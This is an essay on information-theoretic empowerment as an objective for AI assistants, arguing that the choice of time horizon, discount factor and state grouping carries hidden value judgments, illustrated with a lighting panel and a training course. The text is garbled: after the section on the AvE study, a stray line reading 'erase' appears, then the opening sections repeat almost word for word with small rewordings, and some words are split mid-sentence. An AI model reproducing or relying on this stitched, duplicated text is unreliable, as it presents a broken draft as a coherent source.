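# Value judgments in the settings of human-empowerment measures

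## What empowerment measures and what must be chosen to compute it

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much the actions of an agent (a person, an animal or a robot) can change what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure in *Empowerment* as a general guide for creatures and machines with no particular task, and summarized its advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Other researchers have since proposed it as a goal for machines that serve people. A robot or software assistant would act to keep its user's empowerment high, without needing to be told what the user wants.

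To compute a person's empowerment, someone must choose how far ahead to look (the horizon), which actions to treat as available to the person (the action set), and which states of the world to treat as the same outcome (the state grouping). Together, these three choices make up a setting. Two people who agree on every fact about a situation can choose different settings and get different numbers. Sometimes they will even disagree about which of two situations leaves the person more empowered (a ranking reversal). It therefore matters whether choosing a setting is an engineering decision or a judgment about what is important in someone's life.

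### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Two imagined arrangements illustrate the arithmetic. With the lighting panel, a person picks one of sixteen lighting scenes for their home each month, and their occupation stays the same. With the training course, they pick one of two branches each month, and their lighting stays the same. Each sequence of branches leads to a different occupation, so n monthly choices can lead to 2^n occupations.

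The tools for comparing them come from information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948 to study the sending of messages. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about something before anyone observes it. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Sixteen equally likely scenes have an entropy of 4 bits, because four well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. A scene that never changes has an entropy of zero.

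Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing tells you, on average, about another. Let A be the button the person presses and S the scene that follows. Then

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the scene that remains once the button is known. Suppose the person presses buttons at random. On a working panel the scene starts with 4 bits of uncertainty and the button removes all of it, so the mutual information is 4 bits. On a broken panel that lights a random scene whatever the person presses, the scene is just as varied, but the button tells you nothing about it and the mutual information is zero. Variety in the outcome counts only so far as the action accounts for it.

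This quantity still depends on how often the person presses each button. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

C = max I(A;S), over all possible distributions of A.

In Shannon's problem, capacity is the most information a received signal can contain about the signal sent. In empowerment, the actions are the signal sent and the later state of the world is the signal received. Because capacity is the maximum over all probability distributions of actions, it depends only on the channel, which is the table of probabilities linking each action to its results.

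### Empowerment over n steps

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv define n-step empowerment as the most information an agent's sequence of n actions can convey to its sensors n steps later. If Aⁿ is the sequence and S is the final sensor reading, empowerment is the maximum of the mutual information I(Aⁿ;S) over all distributions of action sequences. It is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. The agent chooses the whole sequence in advance, though some later versions let it react along the way. Several later papers on helping people use the state of the world instead of the agent's sensor readings.

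In a world without chance the definition collapses into something much simpler. Each sequence of actions has exactly one result, so no uncertainty about the result remains once the sequence is known, and H(S|Aⁿ) is zero. Maximising the mutual information then means making the final state as uncertain as possible, which happens when every reachable state is equally likely. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show in their introduction to the subject, what comes out is

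empowerment = log₂ (number of distinguishable states reachable in n steps).

A second paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, calculates empowerment on an infinite square grid. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and it senses its position. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 sequences of five moves, but most end in a cell that another sequence also reaches, and each cell counts once. In the paper's example, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control over the world.

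With a horizon of three months, all sixteen buttons available, and every difference between outcomes counted, the panel has sixteen reachable states and scores 4 bits. Earlier scenes leave no trace, so the lighting at the end of the third month depends only on the person's last choice. Under the same settings, the course leads to 2³ = 8 occupations and scores 3 bits, one bit less than the panel because it offers half as many outcomes.

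Most people would probably say the course matters more, but the calculation doesn't include that difference. The gap can be much wider than one bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs environments where the option with the highest empowerment gives a person unlimited influence over things that serve none of their possible goals, while a lower-scoring option would let them achieve all of those goals.

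Noise can reduce the capacity. Suppose a fault makes each button on the panel light either its own scene or the next one, with equal chance (for the last button, the next scene is the first). All sixteen scenes are still reachable, but even someone who knows which button the person pressed has one bit of uncertainty about the scene. The capacity therefore drops from 4 bits to 3, the same as the course's. If the person uses only every second button, those eight buttons lead to eight pairs of scenes that don't overlap, which gives the person eight results they can reliably tell apart.

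With noise, empowerment is the logarithm of what Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, call the "effective" number of successor states. They computed it for a toy taxi on a five-by-five grid, where each attempted move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Over three steps, the taxi had 216 possible action sequences, but in the situations they plotted, its empowerment corresponded to only about 5 to 16 effective outcomes. Such cases usually have no simple formula. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with an arbitrary probability distribution over the action sequences and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average, until the result stops changing.

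Chance causes a different problem when positions vary continuously. Without any noise, every action leads to an at least slightly different position, so every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues add a little artificial noise, which they say can be read as a limit on how finely the agent senses or acts. The modeller must choose how much noise to add.

### What a person could do and what they do

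The maximisation in the definition finds the pattern of actions by the person that carries the most information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this maximising behaviour as a device for scoring a state, with no bearing on what the human will actually do. For example, an agent that seeks empowerment might like to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but would never jump if the fall would cripple it.

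Effective empowerment drops the maximisation and measures the information that a person's actual or assumed behaviour carries into later states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy and illustrates it with a hiker. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there, with trails running down on every side, has high empowerment in the original sense. Effective empowerment measures the influence the hiker exercises by setting off down one trail or another.

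Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ widely. A person who has left their home on the same scene for years has 4 bits of empowerment through the panel but zero effective empowerment. If they chose between two favourite scenes at even odds, their effective empowerment would be 1 bit. If the same person would pick branches of the training course by tossing a coin, all eight occupations would be equally likely, and the course would give them 3 bits of effective empowerment. The course would then be ahead on effective empowerment, 3 bits to 1, even though the panel is ahead on empowerment with the same horizon, buttons and outcomes.

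Researchers who build assistants mostly use the effective version, for practical reasons. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which gave the quantity its current name, points out that a machine can collect samples of what people do but not of what more capable people might have done. Its formula uses the person's current action and a state drawn from a random distance into the future. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead that state tends to be. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Under some assumptions, its method amounts to training an assistant to fill in the stretches of text where the human's typing would have had little influence on what follows.

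Terminology varies between papers. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces empowerment as the maximum but then uses "empowerment" alone to mean the effective quantity, so a reader comparing results has to check which quantity each paper reports.

### Why it looked like a neutral aim

In their 2005 papers on organisms, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggested that sugar helps a bacterium for the same reason that status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person: each lets its owner do more things. A single measure of how much an animal or robot can do could guide its behavior without anyone designing a new reward for each situation.

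Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) applies empowerment to the people around the robot. It starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to harm humans, require it to obey them, and require it to protect itself when the other two laws permit. Salge and Polani share the sentiment but see no way to give it to a machine in words. Lawyers still argue over what counts as harm, and a robot perceives the world so differently from a human that the two may have no common language for it. Channel capacity doesn't require a common language, so they define human empowerment as the capacity from the human's actions to the human's later perceptions, and the robot chooses its own actions to keep that capacity high.

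In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks the human's path. The robot can stand in the beam unharmed, and human empowerment is highest when it does so to let the human through, but only while the human is near enough to use the gap. In a computer game they discuss, a companion character guided by similar quantities stays out of the player's path and shoots enemies who are about to kill the player. Nobody had to program a penalty for death, because a dead player can't influence anything and so has zero empowerment.

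These are small demonstrations, and Salge and Polani did not offer the scheme as a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. Alongside human empowerment, they used the robot's own empowerment to stand in for self-preservation, and the human's influence over what the robot perceives to stand in for obedience. Still, the examples are attractive because the robot does what a considerate helper would do without being told what the human is trying to achieve.

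Later work on assistance developed that last point. Usually, a machine infers a person's goal from their behaviour and helps them pursue it, which goes wrong when the inference is wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed instead increasing the person's ability to control their environment, an objective they called "task-agnostic". They tested an easier-to-compute proxy for empowerment in a user study where people steered a simulated vehicle or device with the machine's help, and reported success.

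 erase

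## What empowerment measures and what must be chosen to compute it

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much the actions of an agent, such as a person, an animal or a robot, can change what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in *Empowerment* as a general guide for creatures and machines with no particular task, and summarized the guidance as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Other researchers have since proposed it as a goal for machines that serve people. A robot or a software assistant would act to keep its user's empowerment high, without having to be told what the user wants.

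To compute a person's empowerment, someone has to choose how far ahead to look (the horizon), which actions to treat as available to the person (the action set), and which states of the world to treat as the same outcome (the state grouping). A setting is one choice of all three. Two people who agree on every fact about a situation can choose different settings and get different numbers. Sometimes they will disagree about which of two situations leaves the person more empowered (a ranking reversal). So it matters whether choosing a setting is an engineering decision or a judgment about what is important in someone's life.

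### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

In one imagined arrangement, the lighting panel, a person picks one of sixteen lighting scenes for their home each month, and their occupation never changes. In another, the training course, they pick one of two branches each month, and their lighting never changes. Each sequence of branches leads to a different occupation, so there are 2^n possible occupations after n months.

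The tools for comparing them come from information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948 to study the sending of messages. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about something before anyone observes it. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Sixteen equally likely scenes have an entropy of 4 bits because four well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify any one of them. A scene that never changes has an entropy of zero.

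Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing tells you, on average, about another. Let A be the button the person presses and S the scene that follows. Then

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the scene that remains once you know the button. Suppose the person presses buttons at random. On a working panel the scene starts with 4 bits of uncertainty and the button removes all of it, so the mutual information is 4 bits. On a broken panel that lights a random scene whatever the person presses, the scene is just as varied, but the button tells you nothing about it and the mutual information is zero. Variety in the outcome counts only so far as the action accounts for it.

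This quantity still depends on how often the person presses each button. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

C = max I(A;S), over all possible distributions of A.

Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the most information a received signal can contain about the signal sent. Empowerment treats actions as the signal sent and the later state of the world as the signal received. Because it is the maximum over all probability distributions of actions, it depends only on the channel, which is the table of probabilities linking each action to its results.

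### Empowerment over n steps

The 2005 definition of empowerment measures how much information about an agent's actions could reach its sensors. The agent can carry out any sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and its sensors give a reading, S, at the end. Its n-step empowerment is the maximum of the mutual information I(Aⁿ;S) over all distributions of action sequences. This is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. The agent chooses the whole sequence in advance, though some later versions let it react along the way. Several later papers on helping people also use the state of the world directly instead of the agent's sensor reading.

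In a world without chance the definition collapses into something much simpler. Each sequence of actions has exactly one result, so H(S|Aⁿ) is zero. Maximising the mutual information then means making the final state as uncertain as possible, which happens when every reachable state is equally likely. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show in their introduction to the subject, what comes out is

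empowerment = log₂ (number of distinguishable states reachable in n steps).

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), calculates empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Most of the 3,125 possible five-move sequences end in a cell that another sequence also reaches, but each cell counts only once. By the same reasoning, an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control over the world.

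Suppose the horizon is three months, all sixteen buttons are available, and every difference between outcomes counts. Earlier scenes leave no trace, so the lighting at the end of the third month depends only on the person's last choice. The panel therefore has sixteen reachable states and scores 4 bits. The course leads to 2³ = 8 occupations, half as many, and scores 3 bits.

Most people would probably consider the course more important, but the calculation doesn't account for that. The gap can be much larger than one bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs environments where the option with the highest empowerment gives a person unlimited influence over things that serve none of the goals they might hold, while a lower-scoring option would let them attain every one of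 those goals.

Noise can lower the capacity even when every scene stays reachable. Suppose a fault in the panel makes each button light either its own scene or the next one, with equal chance, and the last button lights either its own scene or the first. All sixteen scenes are still reachable, but knowing which button the person pressed still leaves one bit of uncertainty about the scene, so the capacity drops from 4 bits to 3, the same as the course's. If the person uses only every second button, those eight buttons lead to eight pairs of scenes that never overlap, which gives the person eight results they can reliably tell apart, or 3 bits.

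With noise, empowerment is the logarithm of what Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, call the "effective" number of successor states. They computed it for a toy taxi on a five-by-five grid, where each attempted move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Over three steps, the taxi had 216 possible action sequences, but in the situations they plotted, its empowerment corresponded to only about 5 to 16 effective successor states. Such cases usually have no simple formula, so the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with a probability distribution over the action sequences and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average, until the result stops changing.

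Where positions vary continuously, the modeller needs to include some noise. Without it, every action leads to an at least slightly different position, so every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues prevent this by adding a little artificial noise, which they note can be read as a limit on how finely the agent senses or acts.

### What a person could do and what they do

In the empowerment calculation, the person acts in whatever pattern carries the most information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this maximising behaviour as a way to score a state, not a model of what the human will do.

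Effective empowerment drops the maximisation and measures the information that a person's actual or assumed behaviour carries into later states. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, credit the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy and illustrate it with a hiker. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there, with trails running down on every side, has high empowerment in the original sense. Effective empowerment measures the influence the hiker exercises by setting off down one trail or another.

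Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ widely. A person who has left their home on the same scene for years has 4 bits of empowerment through the panel but zero effective empowerment. If they choose between two favourite scenes at even odds, they have 1 bit of effective empowerment. If the same person would pick branches of the training course by tossing a coin, all eight occupations are equally likely, and the course gives 3 bits. The course now scores higher than the panel, 3 bits to 1, although the horizon, buttons and outcomes are the same as when the panel scored higher.

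Researchers who build assistants often use the effective version, largely for practical reasons. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that a machine can collect samples of what people do, but not of what they would do under some more powerful strategy. Its formula uses the person's current action and a state drawn from a random time in the future. A discount factor, which is a number between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead that time tends to be. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Under some assumptions, its method amounts to training an assistant to fill in the stretches of text where the human's typing would have had little influence on what follows.

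The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces empowerment as the maximum and then uses the same word for the effective quantity, so a reader comparing results has to check which quantity each result refers to.

### Why it looked like a neutral aim

Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv motivated their 2005 papers by suggesting that all three help in the same way, by letting their owner do more things. A single quantity that captured this could steer an animal or a robot without anyone designing a new reward for each situation.

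Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, extended the idea to the people around the robot. They start from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to harm humans, require it to obey them, and have it protect itself when the other two laws permit. They share the sentiment but doubt that anyone can express it as verbal rules for a machine, because lawyers still argue over what counts as harm, and a robot perceives the world so differently from a human that the two may lack a common language. They instead define human empowerment as the channel capacity from the human's actions to the human's later perceptions, which can be computed without a common language. The robot chooses its own actions to keep that capacity high.

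In one of their simulations, a laser blocks the human's way. The beam doesn't harm the robot, and human empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam with its body so the human can pass. In a computer game they discuss, a companion character guided by similar quantities keeps out of the player's path and kills enemies who are about to shoot the player. Nobody had to program a penalty for death, because a dead player can't influence anything and so has zero empowerment.

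These are small demonstrations, and Salge and Polani did not offer the scheme as a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. They paired human empowerment with two other quantities: the robot's own empowerment, which stands in for self-preservation, and the human's influence over what the robot perceives, which stands in for obedience. Still, the examples are attractive because the robot does what a considerate helper would do without being told what the human is trying to achieve.

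Assistive machines usually infer a person's goal and then help with it, which is hard when there are many possible goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed increasing the person's ability to control their environment instead. They called this objective "task-agnostic" and reported success in a user study of simulated remote control, using a proxy for empowerment that takes less computation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes the empowerment measure and builds a rival one from possible goals, but it also avoids relying on people's actual goals, on the grounds that they change and nobody can predict them with certainty.

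The founders of empowerment made the strongest claims for its neutrality. Klyubin and colleagues wrote that it "does not require one to externally assign meaning" to what an agent senses and does, and considered this its greatest strength. Salge and colleagues called the measure universal and task-independent, with the same structure in most situations "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters". Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, add that a machine can work mostly from the structure of its world model, meaning which actions lead to which states, without a deep understanding of what those states mean to anyone.

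These statements are about tasks, rewards and meanings, so they don't quite amount to the claim that empowerment involves no value judgment. It is easy to see why someone would infer that claim, since no one has told the machine what is good for the person. The obvious place to look for a value judgment is the "minor" parameters.

### When a setting carries a value judgment

A setting carries a value judgment when the facts do not determine it, changing it can reverse a ranking of outcomes, and the reasons for choosing it depend on what matters to people. The judgment is hidden if whoever makes it presents it as a technical choice.

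Many choices fail this test. Facts do not determine whether to report empowerment in bits or in natural-logarithm units, but switching between them multiplies every score by the same number, so it never changes their order. The limit on a motor's power fails for a different reason. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated pendulum in which raising this limit reverses which of two positions has the higher empowerment, an effect they call an inversion. But for a real pendulum, the limit is a fact that an engineer can look up, and getting it right involves no view about what matters.

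People are likely to disagree about the part about reasons. An engineer may have a good reason to stop at three months, since the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. But that doesn't show that the panel leaves the person better placed than the course, and a longer horizon would add occupations but no scenes. Anyone defending the ranking would have to explain why three months is the right horizon for judging this person's prospects, and it is hard to see how they could do that without talking about the person's life. The same is true of deciding which buttons count as real options, or whether two nearly identical scenes are one outcome or two.

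Salge and Polani recognized much of this. Although they call the time horizon by a technical-sounding name, "the central free parameter", they explain its importance with things that are unwelcome to a person now but good for them in the long run. They add a "less obvious" parameter, the choice of which sensors and actions to model. They write that choosing sensors amounts to deciding which distinctions between states of the world are relevant, and that when the sensors are a human's, the choice strongly affects which of that human's capacities the robot will protect.

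## The time horizon

Changing only the time horizon, from three months to five, reverses the ranking of the lighting panel and the training course. The panel scores 4 bits at every horizon, while the course gains one bit per month. At three months the panel leads by 4 bits to 3, at four months they tie, and at five months the course leads by 5 to 4.

The reversal depends on the course continuing, because the horizon can change a ranking only when options grow or shrink at different speeds. If the course stopped after three months, it would lead to eight occupations at every later horizon, and the panel would stay ahead. Anyone who still preferred the course would have to object to the state grouping, which counts a lighting scene and an occupation as equals.

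### What each treatment of time rewards

The original definition fixes a number of steps and uses only the state at the end. Earlier states matter only as a way of reaching that state, and later ones don't count. With a three-month horizon, a job the person could start in month four adds nothing to their score.

Someone could instead count whole paths, including every state along the way. Over three months the panel allows 16³ = 4,096 sequences of scenes, which is 12 bits. The course still gives 3 bits, because the final occupation already reveals which branches the person took. Over n months the panel scores 4n bits and the course n, so the panel now leads at every horizon. Neither way of counting is obviously right, because a summer of travel adds nothing to a final-state score if the person is certain to be home by September, and a whole-path score gives full credit for every change of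 lamps.

Measured empowerment can depend on when it is measured, even if a person's control never changes. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with a display that responds to button presses and an alarm that ignores them. The user observes the display and the alarm alternately. Empowerment over a fixed number of steps depends only on the last observation, so it alternates between 1 bit when that observation comes from the display and zero when it comes from the alarm. Averaging over many starting moments gives half a bit.

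Ji and colleagues use the state at a random stopping time. With a discount factor γ, the probability of stopping at step t is (1 − γ)γᵗ. The average stopping time is γ/(1 − γ) steps, which is one step for a factor of 0.5 and 19 steps for a factor of 0.95. Since the person can't know the stopping time in advance, this version favours options that become available early and stay available.

It is also possible to add up the scores at different horizons. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, define

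discounted empowerment = E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …

where Eₙ is n-step empowerment, λ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the sum runs to the end of the episode (one run of the task). Each term uses whichever pattern of actions is best for that horizon. The sum can therefore credit a person with options that no single plan would keep open. A random stopping time doesn't allow this, because the person needs one plan that works whenever the clock stops.

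These treatments give different answers for the panel and the course:

| Treatment of time | Panel (bits) | Course (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Final state, 3 months | 4 | 3 |
| Final state, 5 months | 4 | 5 |
| Whole path, 5 months | 20 | 5 |
| Random stopping, factor 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Random stopping, factor 0.9 | 3.6 | 9 |
| Discounted sum without end, factor 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Discounted sum without end, factor 0.9 | 40 | 100 |

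The random-stopping figures assume that the home starts unlit, so a clock that stops immediately finds nothing changed.

### Reasons for three months or five

A longer horizon takes more computation, but this doesn't show that the months a shorter one leaves out matter less. If the horizon is three months, for example, months four and five could still be the most important of the person's life.

The calculation already allows for forecasts getting worse with distance, so this doesn't by itself justify a short horizon. If nobody can be sure where a branch of the course leads after five months, the channel is noisier and its capacity is lower, so the later months add fewer bits. Stopping at three months gives them no weight, however good the forecast.

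In this example, letting the assistant reconsider later doesn't make up for its short horizon, though it might in other cases. Each month the panel still offers 4 bits over the next three months and the course still offers 3, so the assistant chooses the panel every time and the person never starts the course.

Jung and colleagues used empowerment to control a simulated pendulum, a bicycle and an acrobot, a two-part robot that swings like a gymnast on a bar. For each, they experimented to find the shortest horizon that would "achieve the desired effect". Three steps were enough for the pendulum and the bicycle, and the acrobot needed five. They report that the horizon, the length of a simulation step and the amount of added noise interact, and that they knew of no disciplined way to set them except trial and error.

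This is a sensible way to tune a pendulum controller, because the designer already knows that the pendulum should balance upright. To tune a person's horizon the same way, the designer would need to know which outcome is good for that person, and empowerment was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Facts about the person matter to the choice of horizon. If the person will die within four months, every option scores zero at five months, so an assistant with that horizon has no reason to prefer any of them. With a three-month horizon, the options can score differently. But the reason for choosing that horizon is that the person's last months are worth improving, which is a value judgment, even if most people would readily accept it.

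### How scores move as the horizon grows

Reversals also occur in examples that researchers built for other purposes. Jung and colleagues work through a world with three states and two actions. State 3 is a dead end, where the agent's actions make no difference. In state 2 the two actions always lead to different places, so the agent has two effective outcomes at every horizon. In state 1 the results of the actions overlap, and the agent has 1.71 effective outcomes after one step, 2.17 after two, and 2.10, 2.05 and 2.02 after three, four and five. State 2 therefore has more effective outcomes at one step, but state 1 has more from two steps onwards, by a shrinking margin.

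They also calculated a form of effective empowerment in which the agent chooses all action sequences equally often. The ranking reverses at the same point, but both scores then fall. By five steps the agent has 1.38 effective outcomes in state 1 and 1.14 in state 2, because many of the sequences end in the dead end. An assistant that models its user as acting at random will therefore rate the user as nearly powerless at long horizons, even if the user could easily avoid the dead end.

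Ji and colleagues compared two discount factors on eight-by-eight grids with walls and narrow openings. With a factor of 0.5, high scores appeared at the central door and in the middle of the areas on either side. With 0.95, they clustered around the door. An agent benefits from open floor around it over a step or two, but over twenty steps it benefits more from being able to reach either area quickly.

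At very long horizons, the differences in empowerment between states can disappear. Schneider and colleagues computed empowerment on a grid at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. At 32 steps the scores were nearly uniform, because the agent could get from almost any cell to almost any other in that time. The researchers treat this as a defect, since an agent can't pursue a score that is the same everywhere.

For a person, a flat score would mean that only permanent losses count. On a twenty-year horizon, two years out of work would not lower the score if the person could catch up by then, while death would still reduce it to zero. Similarly, in Jung and colleagues' example, states 1 and 2 are almost level by five steps, but the dead end is still far below them. Many people would also want help with temporary losses such as the two years out of work, though there is a case for an assistant that guards only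 against permanent ones.

### Whether discounting removes the choice

Schneider and colleagues say their discounted sum removes the need to find the right horizon for each environment. The sum does deal with flattening, because empowerment at short horizons still counts toward the total and differs from place to place. It also avoids a sharp cut-off, such as counting month three in full and month four not at all.

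The discount factor must still be chosen, and that choice can reverse the ranking just as the horizon did. With an infinite sum, the panel scores 4/(1 − λ) bits and the course 1/(1 − λ)², so the course scores higher when λ is above 0.75 and lower when it is below. With the random stopping time, the panel scores 4γ bits and the course γ/(1 − γ), so the ranking also changes at γ = 0.75.

The length of the sum also affects which option leads. With a factor of 0.9, the panel leads if the sum stops at eight months or earlier, and the course leads if it runs longer. Schneider and colleagues run the sum to the end of an episode, which is a natural limit in a game. A person's life isn't divided into episodes, so someone would have to decide where to stop.

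A factor of 0.75 per month halves the weight of an outcome roughly every two and a half months. Few people are that impatient about their careers, so any reasonable factor may well favour the course. But this argument depends on how much weight people's later lives deserve, so it supports a particular value judgment and doesn't remove the need for one.

The factor also has no meaning until someone says how long a step is. With random stopping, a factor of 0.95 gives an average horizon of 19 days if a step is a day, and more than a year and a half if a step is a month. Designers who copy a value from earlier experiments may greatly change the horizon without noticing.

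These criticisms don't apply to the formula's original purpose. Schneider and colleagues use empowerment to train an AI agent before it receives a task, so they can judge their choice of discount factor by how quickly the agent then learns the task. There is no such test for an assistant that empowers a person unless someone specifies what the person should be able to do.

### Time scales that come from the system

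Another way to avoid a value judgment would be to derive the horizon from facts about the system. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) calls the horizon the essential free parameter of empowerment and suggests that a system's dynamics may supply a characteristic value for it.

They studied linear systems, in which doubling the control signal doubles its effect, with noise and a fixed limit on the signal's total power. Each system has a time constant, which describes how quickly it responds to a signal. In simulations with time constants of 3, 1.3 and 0.6 seconds, empowerment had a distinct peak, which came at a shorter horizon when the time constant was shorter. At very short horizons, the signal has had no time to act. At longer ones, the effect of the early part of the signal has faded, so extending the signal adds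 almost nothing, while sensor noise continues to build up. With a perfect sensor, empowerment would approach a finite limit at long horizons in the stable systems they analysed.

An engineer working on a single device can use this result to see which horizons are too short to capture the effect of the controls and which are so long that the early part of the signal no longer matters. These are facts about the device, and the engineer can use them without judging what is good for anyone.

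A person's life has many time scales. Moving a hand takes a second, recovering from a bad night takes a day, and training for a profession takes years. The panel reaches its full 4 bits in one month and stays there, while the course never reaches a peak, so how they change over time doesn't determine a single horizon for comparing them. A designer could score each option at its own best horizon, and the course's lead would then have no upper limit. But this is also a rule about time, and it favours slow projects over quick ones.

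The time when a person has the most influence can also differ from the time when influence matters most to them. A patient may have the most control over their care in the weeks after an operation, yet mainly want to be able to walk at a daughter's wedding next spring. Tiomkin and colleagues' method could in principle find when the patient has the most influence, but not when that influence matters most to them.

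### Whether long-run aims converge

Jacob Cannell has a more ambitious reason to think the horizon needn't be a value choice. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell suggests that whatever people value today, they would want more wealth, health and power, and more options for the future. In discussion of the essay, Cannell connected this to discounting. A patient planner with almost any aim does best by first gathering the means to pursue it, so as the discount factor approaches 1, the best plans for different aims become more like each other and more like the best plan for empowerment. If so, an assistant with a long enough horizon would serve people well without knowing what they wanted.

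Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. A person at a party isn't usually trying to become more capable, even though people may have evolved to like fun because it made their ancestors more capable. Byrnes worried that an AI with Cannell's objective would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them.

Cannell accepted much of this for the short run. An agent that optimized only for a person's empowerment would always have them save their money rather than spend it on an expensive meal. Cannell proposed either learning people's short-term wants directly and using empowerment for the long term, or tuning the discount rate to match the person's own. Both proposals are reasonable, but someone still has to choose the horizon, by deciding where the short term ends or whether the person's present discount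 rate is the right one to use.

The disagreement also came up over a simulated spacecraft that Du and colleagues used in *AvE*. When the software co-pilot gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it tended to hover and prevent a landing, since a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell answered that the game was too short to be a fair test, because a pilot with limited fuel and years to live after touching down would keep more options by landing. This is plausible, and it means that the time horizon can determine whether the same objective prevents a landing or requires one.

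Even for a very patient person, convergence only covers the period of gathering means. It doesn't determine when to use them, and with a discount factor close to 1 there is nearly always a reason to wait a little longer. But people who save, for retirement for example, intend to use their savings eventually. Byrnes's objection is strongest here, because the things people save for are often the things an empowerment score counts as losses.

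### The person's patience and the AI's

So far a single discount factor has stood for two different things: how much less a person's options count the longer they take to arrive, and how much weight the AI gives to the person's power next year compared with today. Ji and colleagues use the same symbol for both, and in one of their grid experiments they set both to 0.95.

Merging the measure's horizon with the assistant's patience can hide a problem, because an assistant can't make up for a short horizon in the measure, however patient it is. Suppose an assistant measures the person's options over three months but cares equally about their score in every future month. It will still choose the panel, because the panel scores 4 bits and the course 3 every time it checks.

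Heitzig and Potham use separate discount factors for the person and the AI in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their measure, individual power, adds up how reliably a person could attain each goal on a list of possible goals. The person's discount factor, γₕ, reduces the credit for a goal with each step the person must wait. The AI's discount factor, γᵣ, sets how much weight the AI gives to people's power at later times.

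One of their examples shows what the person's factor does. A person wants an AI to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time they speak. The AI commits in advance to act only after the person has given the same answer k times in a row, and each answer takes one step. If the answers disagree, the procedure starts again. The person's capability to get what they want is then

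γₕᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γₕᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)].

The numerator is the discounted chance that all k answers are correct. The denominator accounts for attempts that end in disagreement and a fresh start. Each extra confirmation makes a mistake less likely but takes more of the person's time, and γₕ determines how much that delay counts.

If the person's discount factor is 0.99 and the error rate is 10%, obeying the first order immediately gives a capability of 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, and asking for two gives 0.958, so the AI asks once before obeying. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would obey immediately, and with 0.999 it would ask for two confirmations. The choice of discount factor can therefore determine whether the AI checks an order at all.

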